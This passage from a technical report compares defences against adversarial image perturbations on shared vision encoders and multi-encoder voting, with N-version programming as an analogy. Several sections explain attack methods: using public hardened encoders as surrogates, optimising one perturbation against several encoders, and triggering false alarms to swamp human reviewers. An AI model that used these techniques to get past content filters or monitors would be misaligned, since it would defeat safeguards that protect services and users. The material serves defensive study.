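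Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, try to avoid this drawback with ZePAD, a defence that combines two hardened encoders with an unhardened one trained only on the operator's own unaltered images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the more confident classifiers count for more in the final answer.

The researchers tested ZePAD on small networks against AdvEncoder's universal perturbations at 10/255. On one set of house-number photos, average accuracy rose from 66.4 to 94.6 percent on clean images and from 13.1 to 87.0 percent on altered ones. The third encoder probably accounts for much of the improvement on clean images. In a test on animal photos, leaving it out lowered clean accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 percent, but accuracy under attack only from 74.7 to 72.5 percent. ZePAD avoids the trade-off by giving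 up the single shared encoder. The researchers tested it only on classification.

Hardening can hurt performance more on other tasks than on classification. Kowalczuk and colleagues hardened DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with DeACL, a method that also works without labels but that its developers had tested only on classification. The table compares the plain and hardened encoders on clean images, then shows the hardened encoder's results at 8/255 against an embedding attack and against a task attack, which also uses the head.

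| Test | Plain, clean | Hardened, clean | Hardened, embedding attack | Hardened, task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification (accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| STL-10, classification (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| PASCAL VOC, segmentation (overlap) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Cityscapes, segmentation (overlap) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| NYU, distance (error, lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

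Across all the tests, clean classification accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percent of its original value, segmentation overlap fell by 9 to 20 percent, and distance estimation error rose by 11 percent.

Hardening stopped much of the embedding attack but almost none of the task attack. The task attack can succeed with a much smaller shift because it searches for one that changes the head's answer. An operator who tested the encoder only with embedding attacks would have judged it far safer than it was.

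The failure is probably not typical of all hardened encoders, since FARE kept part of LLaVA's performance under attacks on the whole system. The attacks on DINO had twice the budget used in its training. DeACL, as the researchers describe it, also computes its training perturbations on the original encoder, whereas FARE computes them on the encoder it is training, so DeACL may miss the new encoder's own weak points. The only clear gain against the task attack was on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, the dataset used for hardening.

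Protection can also be weak against kinds of changes that the training did not include. Croce and colleagues hardened encoders against small changes to every pixel, then tested them with a limit on the total size of the change, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. The large version of CLIP hardened with FARE agreed with people's similarity judgments 65.4 percent of the time under the first kind of attack and 52.2 percent under the second. A smaller version did about equally well on both, at 71.8 and 70.6 percent. The two limits use different scales, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much protection carries over.

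Ordinary image damage, such as fog, can hurt a hardened encoder more than a plain one. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues measured how much the caption score fell as they made 15 kinds of image damage more severe. The version with FARE lost more than the one with plain CLIP on 13 of them. In fog, it lost 84 percent of its score, against 14 percent for plain CLIP and 57 percent for the larger robust encoder. Both hardened versions did better than plain CLIP under JPEG compression. A photo service would need to test a hardened encoder on foggy and low-contrast pictures before switching, since the service receives those far more often than attacks.

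### Which attackers a hardened encoder stops

The protection depends heavily on which encoder the attacker uses to make the perturbation. In the VEAttack paper, Mei and colleagues attacked the patch tokens of plain CLIP and two hardened versions at 8/255, then gave the altered photos to LLaVA with each encoder. The table shows the resulting caption scores on COCO. The last row comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who attacked the whole assistant with half the perturbation budget.

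| Model used to make the perturbation | LLaVA with plain CLIP | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean photos) | 115.5 | 102.4 |
| Plain CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 |
| The whole assistant, at 4/255 | 3.1 | 40.9 |

FARE almost completely stops an attacker who uses plain CLIP. An attacker who downloads the FARE encoder can cut the score by about half, and one who uses TeCoA can cut it by three quarters. Surprisingly, the attacker does better with a different hardened encoder than with the one in the target system. A company that hardened its own copy of CLIP and kept the weights secret would therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who used a public hardened encoder.

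Mei and colleagues found a similar effect on assistants that don't use this CLIP model. With a budget of 16/255, perturbations made on plain CLIP lowered caption scores by 43 percent for MiniGPT-4, 6 percent for mPLUG-Owl2 and 5 percent for Qwen-VL. Perturbations made on FARE lowered them by 91, 33 and 27 percent.

The likely reason is that a hardened encoder ignores many of the fine patterns that mislead a plain one, so an attacker has to change features that matter to many encoders. Mei and colleagues tracked the patch tokens during the attack and found that perturbations made on FARE also changed plain CLIP's tokens substantially, while those made on plain CLIP hardly changed FARE's.

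Publishing a hardened encoder can therefore protect the services that adopt it but expose services that use different encoders, because it gives attackers a better surrogate for them. However, plain CLIP remains the best surrogate for services that still use plain CLIP.

Operators who can't replace their encoder can instead add random noise to each image before encoding it. In their 2026 study, Malik and colleagues did this with plain CLIP and raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise still helped when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies while making the perturbation, but the researchers caution that it does not protect against an attacker with full access who adapts to the defence.

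A hardened shared encoder can protect better against attackers than separate, unhardened ones. The beta-factor model allows a rough comparison. Suppose two independent safeguards each miss 60 percent of altered banned photos, about the lowest miss rate that the unhardened detectors in Croce and colleagues' test could have had. Then 36 percent of the photos get past both. If the safeguards instead share a hardened encoder, with each missing 25 percent and a β of 0.8, about 20 percent get past both.

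For ordinary errors, though, independent safeguards have the advantage. To match two independent safeguards that each miss 5 percent of unaltered banned photos, two safeguards on the shared encoder could each miss only about 0.3 percent. Hardening also usually makes accuracy on unaltered photos slightly worse.

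## Whether several different encoders reduce the risk

In that comparison, an altered photo counted as a failure only if it got past both safeguards. But in some systems with several encoders, misleading one encoder is enough to spoil the output, so each added encoder gives the attacker another target.

### Three ways to combine three encoders

Suppose a service runs every photo through three encoders, each with its own head, and an altered photo misleads each encoder independently with probability a. If one misled encoder is enough to make the whole system go wrong, the attack succeeds with probability

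1 − (1 − a)³

If the service takes a majority vote, the attacker has to mislead at least two encoders, which happens with probability

3a² − 2a³

If the service accepts an answer only when all three heads give it, the attacker has to mislead all three, and the attack succeeds with probability at most a³. The probability is lower when the wrong answers can differ, because one head may tag the altered wolf as a sheep and another as a goat. The table gives the percentage of altered photos that succeed under each rule.

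| Each encoder misled (a) | Any one is enough | Majority vote | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 65.7 | 21.6 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 72.9 |

If an altered photo fools each of three encoders independently with probability a = 0.3, using all three can more than double the attacker's success rate or cut it to less than a tenth, depending on whether the attacker must fool one encoder or all of them. A majority vote helps only while a is below one half. At a = 0.9, the vote fails on 97 percent of altered photos, so one encoder alone would be slightly safer. Rates that high are realistic for an attacker who can download the encoder. ImageBind gave the attacker's label to 93 percent of photos at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

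Requiring agreement looks best in the table, but the service still needs a way to handle photos on which the heads disagree. If each head is wrong on 5 percent of unaltered photos, independently of the others, the three disagree on about 14 percent of them.

### One perturbation against all three

The table assumes that the encoders fail independently. Suppose instead that 20 percent of altered photos mislead all three encoders, and that each encoder has an independent 0.125 probability of being misled by any other altered photo. Each encoder still fails on 30 percent of altered photos, but the attack now succeeds on 46.4 percent when misleading any one encoder is enough, 23.4 percent under the vote, and 20.2 percent when all three must agree. The rule requiring all three to agree, which reduces the attack's success most when failures are independent, loses the most protection in this example.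 If the encoders always failed together, the attack would succeed on 30 percent of altered photos under all three rules.

An attacker can increase the share of joint failures by optimising one photo against all the encoders at once. How much harder is this than attacking one? As in the model of transfer between encoders, suppose that the gradients of any two encoders have a cosine similarity of ρ. The average of N gradients then has a cosine similarity with each of them of

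√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

For three encoders with perpendicular gradients (ρ = 0), this is 0.58. To a first approximation, the attacker then needs about 1.7 times the budget to disturb all three as much as a separate attack would disturb each. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1.4. So three unrelated encoders might force an attacker to use 8/255 instead of 4.6/255, which makes the attack harder but is a much smaller improvement than the drop from 30 percent to 2.7 percent. The gradients could rule out a joint attack only if they opposed one another, so that whatever harmed one encoder helped another.

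The transfer experiments are consistent with this. Photos optimised against a vision transformer and a ResNet together misled both, and the single pattern from *X-Transfer Attacks* disrupted encoders outside its surrogate pools.

### Feeding several encoders to one language model

Many assistants with several encoders pass each encoder's features through its own projection, then give the language model all the resulting vectors along with the user's question. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested how this affects an assistant's robustness. They paired their most robust encoder, which has about a billion weights, with plain CLIP, with FARE (the hardened copy of CLIP) and with a smaller robust encoder of 632 million weights.

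The table gives caption scores (CIDEr) on COCO and accuracy on TextVQA's questions about text in images. The attacker had full knowledge of the assistant and ran one attack method for 100 steps. The scores are higher than those quoted earlier for the same models because the earlier tests used a stronger combination of attacks.

| Encoders in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean |
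|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 | 44.1 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| Smaller robust encoder | 108.4 | 93.8 | 72.7 | 25.1 |
| Large robust encoder | 110.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 | 24.3 |
| Large robust + plain CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 46.2 |
| Large robust + FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| Large robust + smaller robust | 108.9 | 94.4 | 77.1 | 24.6 |

Adding plain CLIP cut the caption score at 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1, not far above CLIP's score alone. Adding FARE cut it to 64.8, again close to the weaker encoder's score. Two robust encoders together did about as well as either alone, so the second added almost no robustness. Malik and colleagues conclude that a single, highly robust encoder is the better choice.

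An operator might still add CLIP because it improves scores on clean images. It nearly doubled accuracy on TextVQA, from 24.3 to 46.2 percent, and restored the caption score almost to plain CLIP's level. An operator who compared the two designs only on ordinary photos would choose the one with CLIP, which is much easier to attack.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of corrupting one encoder, which an attack on both at once can't show. They built one assistant on DINOv2 and CLIP and another on DINOv2 and SigLIP, then altered only the copy of the image sent to DINOv2 and gave the other encoder the clean photo. A real attacker couldn't do this to a service that runs each upload through both encoders, but the test gives the intact encoder its best chance to correct the error.

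The intact encoder mostly failed to protect the assistant. At an attack strength of 8/255, the caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 with CLIP as the intact encoder and from 125.9 to 25.2 with SigLIP. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photos, fell from 74.4 to 30.3 percent with CLIP and from 79.4 to 37.8 percent with SigLIP. An assistant with CLIP as its only encoder scored 12.5 on captions when CLIP itself was attacked, more than the 6.0 scored by the assistant with an intact CLIP and a corrupted DINOv2.

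A linear head shows how this can happen. If it adds up evidence from two embeddings, its score is

s = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings and w₁ and w₂ the weights on them. An intact z₂ contributes a fixed amount. The attacker changes the score by w₁ · Δz₁, and once this exceeds the margin, the decision flips whatever z₂ contains. A language model is not linear and could in principle learn to ignore an encoder that contradicts the other. But the two encoders process the same photo throughout ordinary training, so there is little in the training data to teach it that.

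The attack in this test went through the language model and used the correct answers, so an attacker who knew only DINOv2 might do less damage. With a one-step attack, the caption scores stayed at 100.8 and 109.8, so an intact encoder helps against weak perturbations.

### What a vote could add

A vote between separate assistants avoids this problem, because a corrupted embedding reaches only one of the voters. How much the vote helps then depends on how many voters one perturbation misleads. In their 2026 study, Malik and colleagues created perturbations using LLaVA with one encoder and tested them on versions with other encoders but the same language model. The table shows caption scores for perturbations of size 8/255, with the clean scores from *Robust-LLaVA* for comparison.

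| Perturbation made on | Plain CLIP | FARE | Smaller robust encoder | Large robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photos) | 126.5 | 117.3 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| Plain CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| Smaller robust encoder | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| Large robust encoder | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Sharing a language model did not make the assistants fail together. A perturbation that ruined the captions of the version with plain CLIP had almost no effect on the others. A vote between plain CLIP, FARE and one of the robust encoders would therefore withstand an attack on plain CLIP. It would probably fail under an attack on FARE, which is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP. Such an attack cuts both models' scores by more than half, and an attacker needs to mislead only two of the three voters.

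Malik and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer well within a family of encoders and poorly between families. This fits the transfer from FARE to CLIP, but not the transfer between the two robust encoders. Perturbations made on one lowered the other's score by about 14 percent, no more than they lowered FARE's. None of these perturbations was optimised against several assistants at once, so the table shows how well a vote would work against an attacker who has guessed one of its encoders, but not against one who knows them all.

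### Programs written independently

Software engineers tested a similar idea in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to one specification and a voter takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

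Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six of those never failed.

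But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those cases, though less than one overlap would be expected by chance.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They also warn that their result comes from one application, and that it shows N-version programming to be less reliable than the theory predicts, not useless.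 Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million new cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

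Using different tools or languages did not remove the overlap in failures. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools and 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

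Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. Average failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed nearly all the faults unique to one program but kept those that two members of a group shared.

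Their figures also allow an estimate of how much the correlation increased failures. If failures were independent, the average group would fail on about 0.3 cases in a million, since each of its three pairs would fail together on about 0.1. The actual average of 131 is more than 400 times that. An operator who multiplied the programs' failure rates would have greatly overestimated how much voting helped.

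Both experiments used random inputs, whereas attackers on a photo service choose theirs. The average failure rate matters little to an attacker, since anyone who found one of the 419 cases could submit it again and defeat every group with two faulty members.

Independence is easier to test for the photo service's encoders than for life-critical software, because encoders under attack fail far more often. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. To show with 95 percent confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million cases without a joint failure. But if each of two encoders fails on 30 percent of altered photos, a few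 hundred photos can distinguish the 9 percent joint failure rate expected under independence from a rate of 25 percent.

### Treating disagreement as an alarm

Knight and Leveson describe systems that use two programs without a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and backup procedures allow a safe landing. In a Swedish railway system, signals turn red when the two programs disagree. Both designs rely on a safe fallback. A photo service could hold a photo for a person to review when its two encoders disagree, though this gets expensive if they disagree often.

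The simplest way to use different encoders is to give the filter its own. If the service blocks a photo whenever either its filter or its assistant flags it, an attacker has to mislead both, which succeeds 9 percent of the time if a = 0.3 and the failures are independent. In the simulated maze, a separate safety encoder worked better than a shared one, but that test had no attackers. An attacker who can alter a photo to target each filter separately may succeed almost always, as one standard attack did on the conventional filters in *UnsafeBench*. If two filters each fail 99.8 percent of the time, independent failures make no practical difference, so any protection has to come from the difficulty of misleading both with the same pixels.

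*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two models with different tasks. One draws boxes around objects and the other outlines them, and the method checks whether they find the same objects in the same places. It gives each model a consistency score and combines the two by their harmonic mean:

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

If one score is 0.9 and the other 0.1, C is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The method therefore raises an alarm even if only one model's output is inconsistent. Clean images scored much higher than perturbed ones. If both models used the same frozen encoder, the check could fail because they might make the same mistake, as some of the CLIP-based systems that Hu and colleagues tested did.

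A second encoder can also be used solely to detect tampering. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to detect attacks on other image classifiers. The detector compares each image with ten sentences such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It uses 200 clean images to find the direction in which these ten similarities vary most, then scores a new image by its position along that direction. It needs no altered images for training and takes 0.009 seconds per image on one graphics processor.

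The detector works because small perturbations move CLIP's embeddings, which is also why CLIP is easy to attack. A simpler version measures how far an embedding has moved in the typical direction of attacked images. Across seven attacks, it scored an altered image higher than a clean one 66 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These attacks were aimed at the classifiers, not at CLIP. An attacker who knew the ten sentences could add a term to the objective that keeps the photo's embedding away from them. In a service that already runs on CLIP, this detector would also depend on the encoder it is supposed to check.

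Detectors trained on altered images can do better on attacks like those in their training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, adapted CLIP to detect altered photos of faces. After training on eight attack methods, the detector was right on at least 99.8 percent of test images for each method. When it was trained on one method and tested on a very different one, accuracy dropped to as low as 94.5 percent. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one attack remained effective against four others. The evaluation included attackers who adapt to the detector.

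ZePAD, the defence from Lei and colleagues that combines hardened and unhardened encoders, flags an image as suspicious when the hardened encoders' confidence exceeds the unhardened encoder's by more than 0.1. This check needs no extra training. It was correct for 82.5 percent of images when the downstream task used the same image collection as the encoders' fine-tuning, and for 79.0 percent when it used a different one. The images came from AdvEncoder, whose universal perturbations are not designed to evade the check.

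### What alarms cost

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its detection threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent and tests on equal numbers of clean and altered images. If a detector caught every altered image in that test, about 98 percent of the images it flagged would be altered.

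Suppose a photo service receives a million uploads a day and 100 of them are altered. The same detector would flag those 100 and about 20,000 harmless photos, so only one flagged photo in 200 would be an attack. If a reviewer takes 20 seconds per photo, reviewing the harmless ones would take about 111 hours a day. If the detector had an error rate like ZePAD's and made mistakes about equally often on clean and altered images, the service would have to review well over 100,000 harmless photos a day.

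Requiring agreement makes it harder to get bad photos accepted, but it also lets attackers trigger alarms on purpose by misleading just one encoder. With three encoders and a = 0.3, an altered photo misleads one or two of them 63 percent of the time. Someone could flood the reviewers with altered but harmless photos, or circulate an altered version of a popular picture so that the service holds it whenever anyone posts it.

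Three encoders also triple the computation for each upload. A search index that stores a vector from each encoder for a billion photos would take up about 9 terabytes instead of 3, but an operator who uses the other two encoders only for the filter avoids the extra storage.

### Training for perturbations that do not carry over

Developers can train models to differ. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) does this with small filters that process an image before it reaches a classifier. The defence places four filters, each with fewer than 1,000 weights, in front of one frozen network and applies them at random. That network remains a single point of failure, but the paper tests whether training can stop a perturbation made for one filter from working when another is applied.

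Let gᵢ be the direction of pixel change that most increases the classifier's error when the image passes through filter i. Guesmi and Shafique define the consensus between two filters as the squared cosine similarity of their directions:

Γ = cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Training penalises a close relative of this quantity, computed from randomly chosen output directions, while also rewarding correct answers on clean and altered images.

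Testing a defense only against attackers who don't know about it can be misleading. The researchers trained one version with the terms that make the filters diverge and one without them. Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the filters, the two versions looked equally good, and the one without the terms classified 76 to 80 percent of altered images correctly, depending on the network. Against an attacker who knew about the filters and averaged over their random choices, accuracy was 48 to 57 percent with the terms and 3 to 10 percent without them.

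The full system was right on 80 to 85 percent of clean images, and the filters added 0.4 milliseconds per image. A rival defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model took 5.5 to 17 seconds. All these attacks used a budget of 4/255.

The mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. The theorem covers a perturbation optimised against one filter, but an informed attacker optimises against all of them. With four perpendicular directions, the average still has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, so a joint attack keeps half its first-order effect on each filter. The proof derives an effect proportional to the cosine and then bounds it by the cosine's square, which is smaller. Because the penalty is squared, it discourages opposed directions as much as aligned ones, although opposed directions would protect best. The measured drop from about 76 to about 54 percent on one network,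 ResNet-v2, suggests that joint attacks retain much of their effect.

Developers could train whole encoders to diverge in this way, but that would take much more compute than training four tiny filters, and the experiment doesn't indicate how well it would work.

### Which differences have evidence behind them

Using encoders with different architectures protects mainly against an attacker who wants a specific result and has only one surrogate model. Targeted attack photos hardly ever transferred between vision transformers and ResNets, but untargeted ones often did. In the assistants that combined DINOv2 and CLIP, two encoders with different training, the language model still failed when only one encoder failed.

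A different training objective seems to help more, since CLIP-based segmentation systems lost much less performance when the attacker's surrogate was an image classifier than when it was an image-text encoder. Differences in training data may explain part of that gap. Perturbations made on CLIP had almost no effect on encoders trained at large scale to resist perturbations, which protects a vote among encoders from an attacker who knows only CLIP.

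The evidence on training data alone is indirect. Classifiers trained on the same records tended to fail the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate records, but no one was attacking them. In the programming experiments, students at separate universities and models from competing companies made the same mistakes on the same task, so encoders from different developers may also share failures.

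Using different input types has the clearest evidence of reducing ordinary failures, because a second sensor can record a fact that no encoder could recover from the first sensor's data. The infrared camera did this for the robot holding a pan of wax. Against attackers, the benefit depends on whether they can alter the second input too. The attacks on ImageBind also worked on thermal images. A thermal camera wired directly to the filter therefore protects much better than a thermal image that arrives in the same upload as the photo.
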